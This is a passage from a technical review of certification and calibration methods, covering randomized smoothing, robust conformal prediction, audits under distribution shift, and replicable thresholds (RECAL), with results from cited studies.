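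Ensembles should also make verdicts more repeatable because they push most majority shares away from 50%, though they can push a share in the wrong direction if the average network scores the wrong class highest. Each added member requires more computation, but Horváth and colleagues offset much of the increase by sampling in stages and stopping early on easy images. This cut the average certification time by a factor of up to 55 for a radius fixed in advance.

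### A published method, run three more times

Double sampling randomized smoothing draws noisy copies from two noise distributions instead of one and combines the results into a tighter bound. *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) is an independent attempt to reproduce its results with the original code. The study ran the main experiments three times, but the description doesn't make clear whether each run also retrained the networks.

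The summary reports CIFAR-10 results within 1.7 points of the published ones, but three of the 63 comparisons in the detailed results show larger gaps. In the worst case, which used the SmoothMix training method, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 60.5%, compared with the published 64.7%. The 95% interval around the new figure was only ±0.6 points, so redrawing the noise cannot explain the gap. A difference in training or settings is more likely.

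Most of the other results agreed well, and intervals on CIFAR-10 ranged from ±0.1 to ±1.8 points. However, double sampling's advantage over the standard bound depended on the type of noise. With ordinary Gaussian noise, its certified accuracy was about the same or slightly lower.

### A false certificate that always repeats

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a certificate that is false in every run. Their classifier checks whether subtracting 210/255 from a single pixel value x and then adding it back returns exactly x. It always would in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding loses some of the final digits, so the check can fail.

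Every noisy copy of a pixel with value 210/255 is the result of adding a number to 210/255, so practically all copies pass. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, randomized smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 using a Hoeffding bound, or 1.9 using Clopper-Pearson. But at a pixel value of 0, which is 0.82 away and so within both radii, only 46% of copies pass and the majority changes. Rerunning with new noise gives the same false certificate because the error comes from the arithmetic, not from an unlucky sample.

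Voráček and Hein extended the trick to whole images. One classifier gets a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, grouped into two classes, even though every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could build this behaviour into a product if it knew which images a regulator would test.

Their repair rounds the noisy image to a grid and draws the rounded values directly, using random whole numbers, so the computer never adds noise to the image in rounded arithmetic. In the pixel example, the repaired method correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6.

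For ordinary networks, the repair barely changes certified accuracy. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the two methods differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two images. Certification took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 when all images shared the same noise, but drawing new noise for each image raised the time to 31.7 seconds.

Sharing noise keeps each certificate valid but makes the errors dependent. One unlucky draw can affect many images, so totals may vary more between runs. The whole-test-set correction no longer applies, because its proof assumes independent draws, and the remaining guarantee is much weaker. The expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images is still at most ten, so the chance of 100 or more is at most 10%.

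### Prediction sets that withstand attacks

Split conformal prediction loses its guarantee if someone alters the test inputs, because the altered inputs no longer resemble the calibration data. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by combining prediction sets with randomized smoothing. Its prediction sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time, on average over calibration draws, even if an attacker changes every test input by up to a radius r.

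The first such method, RSCP, appeared in 2021. It gives each label a score between 0 and 1, where a high score now means a good fit, and averages it over noisy copies of the input. If this average is s, the average for the unaltered input can be at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ ).

RSCP includes a label whenever this upper limit reaches the conformal threshold. So if the set for the clean input would have contained the true label, the set for the attacked input also contains it.

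The formula needs the exact average, but RSCP estimated it from a finite number of copies without allowing for the error, so its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many copies. Suppose the exact average is 0.50, the estimate is 0.45 and r is half of σ. The correct upper limit is 0.69, but the estimate gives 0.65. With a threshold of 0.67, RSCP would wrongly leave the label out.

Ordinary conformal prediction does not have this problem, even with noisy scores. If the calibration and test scores are all estimated from the same number of random copies, they remain exchangeable, and the ranking argument works for the estimates. The attack formula breaks this symmetry because it describes exact averages.

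Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) report in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that Yan and colleagues added the missing correction to RSCP in 2024 and found that it then returned every possible label. Yan and colleagues made the sets smaller again with a new score and special training. Another 2024 method, CAS, uses the whole distribution of scores over the noisy copies instead of only the average. It gives fairly small sets on CIFAR-10, but they grow considerably with fewer than 2,000 copies per input. On ImageNet with a 90% target, CAS could not exclude any label with 2,000 copies.

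Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's own method, BinCP, replaces each score with a yes or no. It has three steps:

1. Fix a share, such as 60%. Choose a score threshold so that, for about 90% of calibration examples, at least 60% of noisy copies score above it for the true label.
2. Lower the required share to allow for an attack, using Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − r/σ). If r is half of σ, this gives 40%.
3. For a new input, return every label for which at least 40% of noisy copies score above the threshold.

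The second step is a single calculation for all inputs, whereas earlier methods needed a separate bound for at least every calibration or test example. Yes-or-no results also allow the tighter Clopper-Pearson bound.

The sampling correction uses a lower bound for each calibration example and an upper bound for each possible label of the new input. All of these bounds must hold at once, so the method raises its coverage target slightly to offset the chance that one fails. With 200 calibration examples, ten classes and a total failure chance of 1%, the failure chance allowed for each bound is less than 0.005%. For a share near 60%, the margin is then about 16 percentage points with 150 noisy copies and 4 points with 2,000.

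On CIFAR-10, BinCP produced small prediction sets with about 150 noisy copies of each image. Its experiments average results over 100 runs with different calibration sets, most with only 100 to 250 examples. These averages hide how much realized coverage varies with calibration sets this small. For attacks measured by the sum of all pixel changes, another kind of smoothing lets BinCP calculate the shares exactly, so there is no sampling error to correct and no noise to redraw.

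### Predicting the radius instead of sampling it

Two methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling for each new input by accepting a guarantee that holds only on average over inputs.

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the majority share from the clean image alone. On a calibration set, they estimate the share by sampling and compute how far each prediction exceeds the estimate's Clopper-Pearson lower bound. They use a conformal threshold on these differences as a single offset and subtract it from every later prediction. If the network predicts a share of 93% and the offset is 5 points, the radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.88), or 0.29.

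Averaged over three seeds, certified accuracy with the predicted radius was at most 0.84 percentage points below that of sampling with 10,000 copies on four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, it was 70.3% instead of 70.9%. But this comparison allowed both methods a 25% chance of error, whereas Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. Sampling can reach the stricter level with a slightly lower bound. To reach it, the predicted radius needs an offset large enough to cover nearly all of the network's worst overestimates, and using more copies at calibration does not remove them.

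Redrawing the noise usually corrects a false certificate from sampling, but the prediction network returns the same oversized radius every time it is given the same image. An attacker could search for such images, and the conformal guarantee does not cover them, because an input chosen for its error is not exchangeable with the calibration data.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) does allow for altered inputs. Its method, ProxC, approves an image at a fixed radius r if the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. Only the original images, before any attack, need to be exchangeable. ProxC guarantees that, on average, at most a fraction α of inputs are approved even though an attack has changed their label.

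To set the threshold, they run the full sampling certificate on n unlabelled calibration images. Only images that fail it can lead to a false approval. The threshold is the lowest for which

(1 + number of failed images approved) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ ).

The right-hand side shrinks quickly as the radius grows. The table shows the effect for α = 5% and σ = 0.5, along with results for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. Measured false approvals include every image that ProxC approved but the sampling certificate refused.

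| Radius | Reduced error limit | Calibration images needed to approve anything | Certified by sampling | Approved by ProxC | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 19 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 36 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 62 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 244 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 1,203 | 45.5% | – | – |

Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500 calibration images, which probably explains the missing result at a radius of 0.75. A version that samples heavily during calibration can reach that radius.

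ProxC uses only one noisy copy of each image, so its decisions are less repeatable than those based on full sampling. If half of an image's noisy copies clear the threshold, the image will be approved in half of all runs, however large the calibration set. Recalibrating adds a second source of variation because it changes the threshold for every image. For a vision transformer at radius 0, the measured false approval rate reached 5.8%. The guarantee permits this because its 5% limit applies to the average.

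The errors allowed by the 5% limit can also be concentrated in one class. If 1% of inputs belong to a rare class and ProxC wrongly approves all of them under attack, that uses only a fifth of the allowance. Randomized smoothing limits the chance of error to 0.1% for those inputs too.

In return, ProxC needs only 51 passes through the network per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those are used to choose the label. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested running the full certificate on every image ProxC rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this combination approved 72.4% of images, with an average of 829 passes per image. That is more images than sampling alone certified, because the total includes ProxC's false approvals. The combined system's guarantee still holds only on average.

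## Can random resplits show that a guarantee will hold on new groups or later data?

Random resplits can't show this, because a random split makes the calibration and test data exchangeable by construction. No rerun therefore tests exchangeability, the assumption most likely to fail in deployment. Suppose an engineer pools records from five hospitals and reruns the pipeline on 1,000 random splits. The results depend only on those records, so they would be the same whether or not a sixth hospital resembled the first five.

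Splitting the same pool by group or by date gives some evidence about new groups and later data. In several published experiments, rules that stayed within their budget under random splits exceeded it when the data was split by group or date.

### Holding out whole groups

Zhou and Wang compared random and grouped splits on synthetic data from six groups. The groups differed in their share of errors (5% to 45%), in how well the detector separated errors from other inputs, and in how high its scores were overall. Random splits mixed all six groups, while grouped splits calibrated on three and tested on the other three. The table shows how often each rule exceeded its error budget in 100 trials, with δ = 10%. The last column covers a stricter rule, explained below.

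| Rule | Budget | Random splits | Grouped splits | Grouped, strictest threshold of any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting | 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting | 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| Naive | 10% | 49% | 49% | 22% |

For Clopper-Pearson at a 10% budget, the 95% interval is 19–37%, so chance doesn't explain the excess over δ. The 11% at the strictest budget could easily be due to chance. Six groups can form only 20 such splits, so the trials are good evidence about these six groups but weak evidence about a seventh.

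The violation rates of 9–30% in Zhou and Wang's abstract come from synthetic groups, although the abstract attributes them to unseen machine types and image generators. Results on real data were mixed. Zhou and Wang calibrated the detector of AI-generated images on four image generators and tested it on three others. Clopper-Pearson violations rose from 0% to 2% at a 10% budget and to 6% at a 20% budget, both still below δ. For machine sounds at a 40% budget, violations rose from 0–2% to 18–26% with three of the four detectors.

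The image result looks reassuring only because it averages over many choices of held-out generators. At the threshold for a 20% budget, fakes made up 0–2% of the accepted images for the two easiest generators, BigGAN and GLIDE, and 23–30% for Midjourney and VQDM. Zhou and Wang class VQDM, ADM and Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the hardest generators, and whether a run exceeded the budget depended almost entirely on how many of these three were in the test set. No run with at most one of them exceeded it, while 21% of runs with two did and every run with all three did. Only one of the 35 possible trios contains all three, so if every trio is equally likely, the overall violation rate is about 10%, even though the detector exceeded the budget every time on that trio.

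For machine sounds, valves caused nearly all the violations. With one of the detectors, 63% of runs with valves in the test set exceeded the 40% budget, and no other runs did. That detector barely beat guessing on valves, with an AUROC of 0.545. Half the clips were abnormal, so close to half of the valve clips it accepted would be abnormal too, which is well over the budget.

Random splits hide such a group because they always mix it with the others in the same proportion. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) gives the exact relationship for prediction sets. If a hard group makes up a share π of the pool and pooled coverage is 1 − α, coverage in the hard group is

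1 − α − (1 − π) × (coverage of the rest − coverage of the hard group).

If a group makes up 10% of the pool, pooled coverage can be exactly 90% even when coverage is 63% for that group and 93% for the rest. If all the new data come from that group, coverage drops to 63%.

Zhou and Wang also tried a more conservative rule, which splits δ among the calibration groups, computes a threshold for each, and deploys the strictest. Clopper-Pearson violations on the synthetic data fell to 0–7%, but the answer rate fell from 62% to 2% at a 10% budget. For images, it fell from 70% to 3% at a 40% budget. Each synthetic group had only 200 calibration examples, and with δ divided among three groups and 200 thresholds, a 10% budget requires at least 83 answered inputs in every group, even if none is wrong. Even this rule has no guarantee for a new group, which may be harder than any in the calibration data.

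### Calibrating on the past

The speed of a satellite internet link changes from second to second, and an operator who promises more than the link delivers will drop connections. The BG-CFQS method forecasts Starlink speeds cautiously and is designed to overestimate them in at most 35% of decisions. Sharma, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Risk-Controlled Throughput Forecasting Actually Control Risk?*, reproduced it on the same three recordings, from Chicago, Osnabrück and Victoria, and changed only the split. In the temporal split, they trained, calibrated and tested the method on successive blocks of time.

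| Split | Average rate of over-promising | Recordings within the 35% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Original publication | 34.9% | 3 of 3 |
| Random | 34.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Temporal | 37.7% | 1 of 3 |

The result on random splits makes a faulty reimplementation unlikely. The size of the temporal failure is much less certain, because each recording provides only one test period. An earlier temporal run gave an average of 39.1%, with no recording within budget. A later comparison of several budgets, also on temporal splits, gave an average of 28.9% at the 35% budget, with two of the three recordings within budget. The settings probably differed between the two.

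Fixed calibration can miss the budget in either direction. On a fourth dataset, a standard conformal threshold over-promised in 42.3% of decisions because the test month was slower than the calibration month. On the three original recordings, it over-promised in an average of 29.3% of decisions, which wasted capacity that the operator was willing to promise. Sharma and colleagues got much closer to the budget by adjusting the threshold after every observed outcome. The average rate stayed within 1% of every budget they tried, including 35%. However, this method needs constant feedback, and they don't offer a finite-sample guarantee for it.

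Some failures show up under random splits if someone looks for them. In the slowest tenth of cases, BG-CFQS over-promised 85% of the time even when the split was random. A random test set contains slow periods because they were in the pool it was drawn from.

An earlier experiment on Australian electricity data shows the effect of time order more clearly. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) used earlier data to predict transfers between two states at each of 3,444 points over two and a half years. With a 90% target, coverage was 85.2% in time order and 89.9% after they shuffled the same data at random as a control. The shortfall came from a long stretch in the middle, when transfers were harder to predict. Coverage later recovered, so an audit of the last few months alone would have missed the shortfall.

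### Changing the inputs

Xie, Ng and colleagues (2026) tested a certificate against deliberate changes to its inputs in *When Should a Low-Light Pipeline Generate?* Their system brightens dark photographs with one model and replaces some regions with the output of a second model. A conformal threshold limits to 10%, on average, the share of images that the replacements make worse, as measured by a standard perceptual similarity score. They calibrated the threshold on 30 images and applied it unchanged to 65 others, adding noise, blur or darkness at three strengths.

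| Change to the images | Made worse | Made worse after adding an input check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Noise | 4.6–10.8% | 0–1.5% |
| Blur | 10.8–56.9% | 0% |
| Mild darkening | 27.7% | 20.0% |
| Stronger darkening | 15.4–32.3% | 0–4.6% |

Noise lowered the scores that the system uses to choose regions, so the system replaced almost nothing and the noise did little harm. Blur and darkening could leave those scores high while changing which model was better. The mildest blur did the most damage, so a change that looks small can still be harmful.

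The input check compares each image's brightness and sharpness with the range in 60 unaltered calibration images and blocks replacements that fall outside that range. It needs no labels. It caught every blurred image but only 32% of the mildly darkened ones, because many of those were no darker than some of the calibration images.

A model can give a different result later even for the same photograph. Xie and colleagues found that GSAD, one of the enhancement models they tested, gave either good or poor outputs depending on the state of the running program, even with identical inputs, weights and random seeds. A certificate calibrated in one state may not hold in the other.

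### How far can coverage move?

Without a shift, realized coverage follows the beta distribution described earlier. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, show how a shift moves that distribution. Let F be the distribution function of the calibration scores and G that of the new scores. If a calibration would have had coverage B on the old data, its coverage on independent new data is

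G(F⁻¹(B)).

Suppose the score is the size of a prediction error and the errors are normally distributed around zero. If new errors are r times as large as the calibration errors, the coverage becomes

2Φ( Φ⁻¹((1 + B)/2) / r ) − 1.

The table applies this to a threshold with exactly 90% coverage on the old data.

| Size of new errors | Coverage on new data |
|---|---|
| 20% smaller | 96.0% |
| Unchanged | 90.0% |
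| 10% larger | 86.5% |
| 20% larger | 83.0% |
| 50% larger | 72.7% |
| Twice as large | 58.9% |

More calibration data only makes the threshold a more precise estimate of the wrong value. With 1,000 calibration examples, if errors grow by 10%, the share of calibrations with coverage below 90% rises from about 48% to more than 99.9%.

Ramos and colleagues also cover data that come in clusters, such as many similar images of each patient. In the extreme case, when all the scores within a cluster are nearly the same, the effective sample size is the number of clusters. For 1,000 images from 50 patients, the standard deviation of realized coverage is then 4.1 points instead of 0.95. Random resplits of the individual images would not reveal this larger spread, because they put images of each patient on both sides of the split and so produce results that match the formula for 1,000 independent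 images.

Barber and colleagues bound the loss of coverage without assuming a particular kind of shift. They use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data points are independent and dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of calibration point i and that of the new point, ordinary split conformal prediction loses at most

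2 × (d₁ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1).

If every distance is 0.02, for example, average coverage can fall by at most four percentage points.

Giving older data less weight can tighten the bound when the distribution drifts. If each calibration point counts 0.99 times as much as the next one and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per step, the coverage loss is at most two percentage points, however long the record is. After a sudden change, the bound on the loss is 0.99 to the power of the number of steps since the change, which is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300. These weights reduce the effective sample size to about 200, even if the record contains many thousands of points. On the electricity data, this weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% and made the intervals 7% wider.

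These formulas give a limit on the loss for an assumed size of shift, so they don't predict what will happen next year. Random resplits contain no information about how large the shift will be.

### What shift-aware certificates assume

If the mix of inputs changes in a known way, reweighting the calibration data can restore the average guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this method, which weights each calibration example by how common such inputs are in the new data relative to the calibration data. If patients over 70 make up 20% of the calibration data but 40% of a new hospital's patients, each calibration patient over 70 gets a weight of 2 and each younger one gets 0.75.

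The method assumes that similar patients have the same distribution of outcomes in both places. It also needs accurate weights. *KMM-CP* (2026) explains that every kind of input in the new data must also be possible in the calibration data. An image generator unlike any in the pool breaks this condition, because the pool has no similar images to give more weight to.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which makes coverage more variable, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. In the hospital example, 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of about 800. High-probability guarantees can loosen much more than this reduction suggests if they rely on the largest weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a rare group has a weight of 21 and everyone else has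 a weight of about 0.99. A bound based on the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. The effective sample size falls by only about a sixth under the usual formula, so a better bound can recover most of the loss.

Not knowing the weights makes certification far harder. In the synthetic audit by Liu and colleagues, a procedure given the exact weights issued certificates in 583 of 1,024 settings, while the practical version, which estimates them, did so in 8. Even the practical version needs the engineer to sort inputs into categories beforehand and assumes that only the sizes of those categories change. Liu and colleagues also prove that if an engineer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no amount of data is enough to certify reliably in every such case. When they tried to carry a certificate from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about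 news stories, the procedure did not issue one.

For entirely new groups, *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) assumes instead that the groups themselves are exchangeable, as they would be if the old and new hospitals were a random sample from one population. The method gives every calibration group the same total weight and reserves an equal share for the new group. A 90% target then requires at least nine calibration groups, however many examples each contains, so Zhou and Wang's seven generators would be too few. The guarantee is an average over new groups, so coverage in one hard group may still be very low.

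*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends this approach to new groups that already have some labelled examples. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses recent labels from the new population to train a second model that finds inputs on which the old model is likely to fail. Fresh labels are often the simplest solution because, with enough of them, an engineer can certify a fixed threshold directly on the new data without any assumption linking the two populations.

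### Running a paired audit

A paired audit combines a test on grouped or temporal splits with the random-split control described earlier. Both should use the same pool, rule, budget and sample sizes, so that they differ only in how the data are split. A full rerun must also exclude the held-out groups from training and tuning. In the table, "over" means violations are more frequent than the guarantee allows.

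| Random splits | Grouped or temporal splits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Within | Within | No harmful difference among the groups or periods tested |
| Within | Over | A shift between groups or periods breaks the guarantee |
| Over | Over | A coding error, or a rule with no guarantee; fix this before looking for a shift |
| Over | Within | The same fault, hidden by easier test groups |

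The naive rule in Zhou and Wang's experiment belongs in the third row. It exceeded its budget in 49% of trials with each kind of split, so comparing the two gave no sign of the large differences between the groups.

Auditors should report each held-out group separately, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in intensive care using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals, with separate hospitals for training, choosing patient groups, calibration and testing. The study calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement. With all test hospitals pooled, this brought coverage in the worst group closer to the target for all three prediction models, by 0.3 to 1.9 points on average. When each hospital was evaluated separately, the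 gains shrank, and for one model the method did worse than ordinary calibration.

The number of groups limits what a successful audit can show. If seven held-out groups all stay within budget, up to 35% of similar groups could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% at the same confidence takes 29 groups with no failures. These figures assume that the tests are independent and that the groups are a random sample of those the system will encounter. Engineers rarely choose their data sources that way, so the true uncertainty is larger.

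Temporal audits also have only one historical record to test on. Moving the cutoff forward in steps gives several test periods, but neighbouring periods tend to be alike. In *Conformal Risk Sharing*, Kazlauskaite (2026) certifies limits on what members of a cost-sharing group will pay, treating each block of time, such as a year, as one data point. If conditions may be changing, she calibrates on the most recent blocks and recommends recertifying periodically.

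## Can two analysts be made to obtain the same certified predictor?

Two analysts who calibrate the same frozen model on independent data almost never get the same predictor. Each analyst's threshold is one of their own calibration scores, and if scores vary continuously, the probability that two independent samples share a score is zero. Both predictors can still have valid 90% guarantees.

For many purposes, the difference between the two analysts' predictors hardly matters. Papamichalis and colleagues show that the share of inputs on which only one predictor's set includes the true answer equals the gap between their realized coverages. With a 90% target, that share averages about 1.1% with 1,000 calibration examples and 0.5% with 5,000. The sets themselves differ far more often, because a small change in the threshold also adds or removes wrong labels.

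Identical predictors matter when people compare or reuse the predictor itself. For example, a regulator may repeat a vendor's calibration and expect the same result, two hospitals may separately validate a diagnostic model they plan to deploy together, or a server may store prediction sets that recalibration would make outdated.

It is often easier for one analyst to calibrate and the others to copy the threshold. The regulator can test the vendor's frozen threshold on fresh data with a Clopper-Pearson bound, and the hospitals can pool their calibration scores without exchanging patient records. Independent calibrations that agree exactly are mainly useful when nobody wants to rely on a threshold that someone else chose. They also leave little to gain from the best-of-20 selection described earlier.

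### Replicability and the shared seed

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, introduced a definition of agreement between runs that later work calls replicability. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if, for every data distribution,

P( A(D; r) ≠ A(D′; r) ) ≤ ρ.

D and D′ are independent datasets from the same distribution, and both runs use the same string of random numbers, r. With ρ = 0.1, the probability that the two runs produce different outputs is at most 10%.

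Analysts can easily share r by publishing a random seed. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning*, point to learning tasks that no algorithm can solve replicably without a shared seed. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and stability in learning*, prove that replicable algorithms must use randomness, except in trivial cases. For any deterministic rule, there are borderline distributions where small differences between datasets decide the output. A random cutoff is unlikely to fall near any given distribution.

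### Rounding up to a random grid

RECAL, the calibration method that Papamichalis and colleagues propose, uses the shared seed to place a grid of permitted thresholds. Before calibrating, the analysts agree on the frozen model and its score, the error budget α, a grid width β and a seed. The seed gives an offset u between 0 and β, and the permitted thresholds are u, u + β, u + 2β and so on. Each analyst then does the following:

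1. Compute the usual split conformal threshold t from their own calibration data.
2. Round t up to the next permitted value, u + β⌈(t − u)/β⌉.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the rounded threshold.

Suppose two hospitals get thresholds of 0.612 and 0.618, and the grid width is 0.05. If the seed gives an offset of 0.031, the permitted values include 0.581 and 0.631, and both hospitals round up to 0.631. If the offset is 0.013, the permitted values include 0.613 and 0.663, so the first hospital rounds up to 0.613 and the second to 0.663. The hospitals end up with different thresholds only if a grid point falls between the two original thresholds, which has probability 0.006/0.05, or 12%.

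Rounding the threshold up never removes labels from a set, so average coverage stays at or above 90% for any grid and any offset. A wider grid makes the two analysts more likely to get the same threshold but adds more labels. If the rounded thresholds still differ, they differ by at least one grid step, which is eight times the original gap in the example.

The experiments use a grid step that spans a fraction √(2α(1 − α)/n)/ρ of the scores near the threshold. Rounding adds half a step on average. For a 90% target and ρ = 10%, this gives the following approximate figures.

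| Calibration examples | Coverage spanned by one grid step | Average coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.4 points | Approximation fails |
| 5,000 | 6.0 points | 93.0% |
| 25,000 | 2.7 points | 91.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.3 points | 90.7% |

With 1,000 examples, one grid step spans more than the ten percentage points between 90% and full coverage, so rounding often produces prediction sets that contain every label. Choosing β also requires an estimate of the density of scores near the threshold, which the analysts get from a separate public sample. Because this estimate can be wrong, Papamichalis and colleagues recommend making the grid 1.5 times as wide as the formula gives.

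### Why perfect agreement is impossible

No useful procedure can make the analysts agree every time, even with a shared seed. If two independent datasets always gave the same predictor, the predictor would depend only on the seed. For example, a procedure could use the seed to return every label with probability 90% and no labels otherwise. Its average coverage would be exactly 90% for any distribution, but its prediction sets would contain no information about the input. Papamichalis and colleagues prove that any perfectly replicable procedure with coverage near 90% for every distribution must include about 90% of all possible labels on average.

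Without a shared seed, no procedure can, for every distribution, both produce one particular threshold more than half the time and reliably keep coverage close to the target. The proof shifts the distribution of scores upward in tiny steps. Each step barely changes the data, so it barely changes the probability of each output, and a different threshold cannot become the one produced more than half the time. The favoured threshold therefore stays the same while the correct one moves, until coverage is no longer close to the target.

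Analysts without a seed can still limit themselves to two thresholds by rounding up to a fixed grid. With enough data, all their original thresholds fall within a range narrower than one grid step. That range contains at most one grid point, so rounding up gives at most two adjacent values, though the analysts do not know in advance which two. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of guarantee list replicability and studies it because agreement on a single output is generally unachievable.

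### How much data agreement needs

Let ε be the largest permitted gap between realized coverage and its target. Each grid step can then span only about ε of coverage. For the analysts to disagree at most a fraction ρ of the time, their thresholds before rounding must typically differ by no more than about ρε of coverage. Sampling noise shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so n must grow as 1/(ερ)². Halving either ε or ρ therefore requires four times as much data.

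Papamichalis and colleagues also prove that no other method of choosing a threshold can avoid this growth. They consider scores that fall below 1/2 with probability m. An accurate threshold must be above 1/2 if m is slightly below 1 − α, and below 1/2 if m is slightly above it, so the analyst's choice has to switch sides as m rises. With n examples, the probability of choosing the lower side can't go from near 0 to near 1 over a range of m much narrower than 1/√n. Within that range, two analysts often choose differently. Sharing a seed can move the range but not shrink it, so keeping disagreement rare requires a range no wider than about ρε.

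The proof establishes the growth rate but only loosely bounds the amount of data needed. For a 90% target, ε of two points and ρ of 10%, the sufficient condition requires 720,000 calibration examples, even when scores are spread evenly near the threshold, while the proven minimum is below 50. In simulations with ε of four points and the same ρ, about 36,000 examples were enough, compared with 180,000 under the sufficient condition. The required number grew as 1/(ερ) to the power 2.09 (95% interval 1.99 to 2.28), which is consistent with the predicted power of 2.

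It may also be possible to achieve replicability with less extra coverage than RECAL adds. Papamichalis and colleagues say that any replicable threshold method must enlarge its sets by roughly as much as RECAL does. But with 5,000 examples and ρ = 10%, their simplified lower bound on the excess coverage allowance is 0.2 points, while RECAL added about 3 points on most of the language models they tested.

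### Language models with long vocabularies

The language-model experiment used sets of possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Papamichalis and colleagues calibrated four small models on text from Wikipedia, with a 90% target and 5,000 calibration contexts per analyst. They compared 100 pairs of calibrations for each model, using ρ = 10% for RECAL.

| Model | Contexts with equal sets, ordinary calibration | Pairs with identical predictors, RECAL | Coverage, RECAL | Average set size, ordinary → RECAL |
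|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24% | 90% | 92.7% | 353 → 546 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 40% | 93% | 92.8% | 109 → 172 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 96% | 95.4% | 97 → 1,165 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55% | 89% | 93.0% | 84 → 133 |

Under ordinary calibration, at most 4% of pairs had identical predictors, and those were ties caused by both analysts sampling from the same finite pool. The sets differed less than their low agreement suggests, because two sets count as different if even one token among hundreds differs. On average, they differed by only 5 to 20 tokens.

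RECAL enlarged the sets by 55% to 59% on three models and about twelvefold on Qwen2.5. The method ranks tokens from most to least likely and includes them until their total probability reaches roughly the threshold. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of almost 152,000 tokens, most of them extremely unlikely in any given context, so raising the threshold slightly can add a huge number of tokens but little coverage.

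Even the twelvefold figure is unstable. In a second batch of runs with the same settings, the Qwen2.5 prediction sets averaged 15,575 tokens, and with the recommended wider grid they averaged 60,880. This is probably because the rounded threshold is sometimes high enough to include the entire vocabulary, and a few such cases dominate the average. A different score that penalizes low-ranked tokens avoided the problem. With that score, RECAL gave identical predictors in 92% of pairs, and the sets averaged 53 tokens. The smaller size comes from the new score, since rounding never makes a set smaller.

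Calibrations with RECAL rarely disagree, but the disagreements are large. For Llama, two ordinary calibrations differed by 5 tokens per context on average. With RECAL, 36 of 40 pairs matched exactly, but the other four differed by 151 tokens per context, which raised the overall average to 15. RECAL therefore made Llama less consistent for someone who cares more about similar answers than identical ones.

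A larger model does not remove the need for rounding. Across five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, agreement under ordinary calibration rose only from 16% to 40%. The sets grew less in image classification. On ImageNet, with 25,000 calibration images, RECAL gave identical predictors in 87% of pairs and enlarged the sets by 17%.

### Four small hospitals

Papamichalis and colleagues also tried RECAL on heart-disease records from hospitals in Cleveland, Budapest, Long Beach and Zurich. They trained a model on 150 Cleveland patients, froze it, and calibrated it separately at each hospital with about 120 to 200 patients. They relaxed ρ to 30% or 50% because the samples were small.

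Pairs of hospitals obtained identical predictors in 78% to 96% of trials, mostly because the shared predictor rarely ruled out either of the two possible answers, disease or no disease. The prediction sets contained 1.7 to 1.9 answers on average, and coverage was 97% to 99%.

This is because, with 120 patients, ρ = 30% and the recommended safety factor, the grid formula gives a step of about 19 points of coverage, nearly twice the ten points available above a 90% target. Pooling the calibration scores would give the hospitals a common threshold without rounding, but the average guarantee would then apply to the pooled mix of patients and not to each hospital separately.

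### Combining several splits

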